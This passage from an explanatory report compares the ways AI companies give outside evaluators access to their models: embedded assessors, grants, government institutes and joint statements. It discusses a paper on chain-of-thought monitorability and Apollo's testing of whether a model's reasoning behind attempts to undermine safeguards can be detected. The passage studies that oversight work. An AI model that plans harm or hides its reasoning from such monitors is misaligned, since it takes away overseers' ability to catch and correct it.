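Universities have almost no part in embedding. The assessors at both companies are non-profits, a consulting firm and other private organisations, so embedding connects the companies with a small community of professional evaluators more than with academics. Secrecy limits how far knowledge can spread even among those evaluators. Clubic reports that METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees. Academics will learn only what remains in the published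 reports after redaction.

### Joint statements

Before they worked at OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni were the first two authors on a 2025 paper about chain-of-thought monitorability. This is the chance to catch a model planning something harmful by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. About 40 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, universities and non-profits signed the paper. They warned that new training methods could destroy monitorability, and asked developers to measure it and try to preserve it.

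A statement like this gives both communities a shared concept and makes it respectable to worry about. It is also quick, since nobody has to negotiate access. In its work at OpenAI, Apollo will now test whether the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine safeguards would be detectable. That is very close to the question the paper raises, although Apollo might well have studied it without the paper.

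The signatories couldn't bind their employers. Employees' comments to Axios in November 2026, described earlier, suggest the warning was correct, but no public evidence shows whether companies trained their models differently because of it.

### Comparing the arrangements

Nobody has measured these arrangements against each other, so the entries below are rough judgements. Speed means how soon a finding could reach someone able to act on it.

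| Arrangement | Depth of access | Independence from the company | Freedom to publish | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint posts and leave | High, for one person | Low | Limited | Fast inside, slow outside |
| Company grants | Usually none | Medium | High | Years |
| Released models and credits | Low | High until access ends | High | Months |
| Usage data from companies | Medium, and the company selects it | Low to medium | Varies by contract | Years |
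| Safe harbours and flaw reports | Low | High | High, often after a delay for repairs | Days to weeks |
| Public computing | None | High | High | Years |
| Government institutes | Medium to high | High, but ministers have influence | Medium | Weeks |
| METR at Anthropic | Very high | Medium to high | Fairly high | Fast inside, months outside |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Medium to high | Medium | Limited | Fast inside, months outside |
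| Joint statements | None | Mixed | High | Months |

The deepest access tends to come with the tightest limits on publishing, and METR's position at Anthropic is the main exception. Some combinations of arrangements would work better than any one alone. For example, the doctoral student will never work inside the company, but an embedded evaluator could look up how many patients' questions contain spelling mistakes and publish that number, which would be of little use to a competitor. The student could then use it to estimate how many people had received worse advice.
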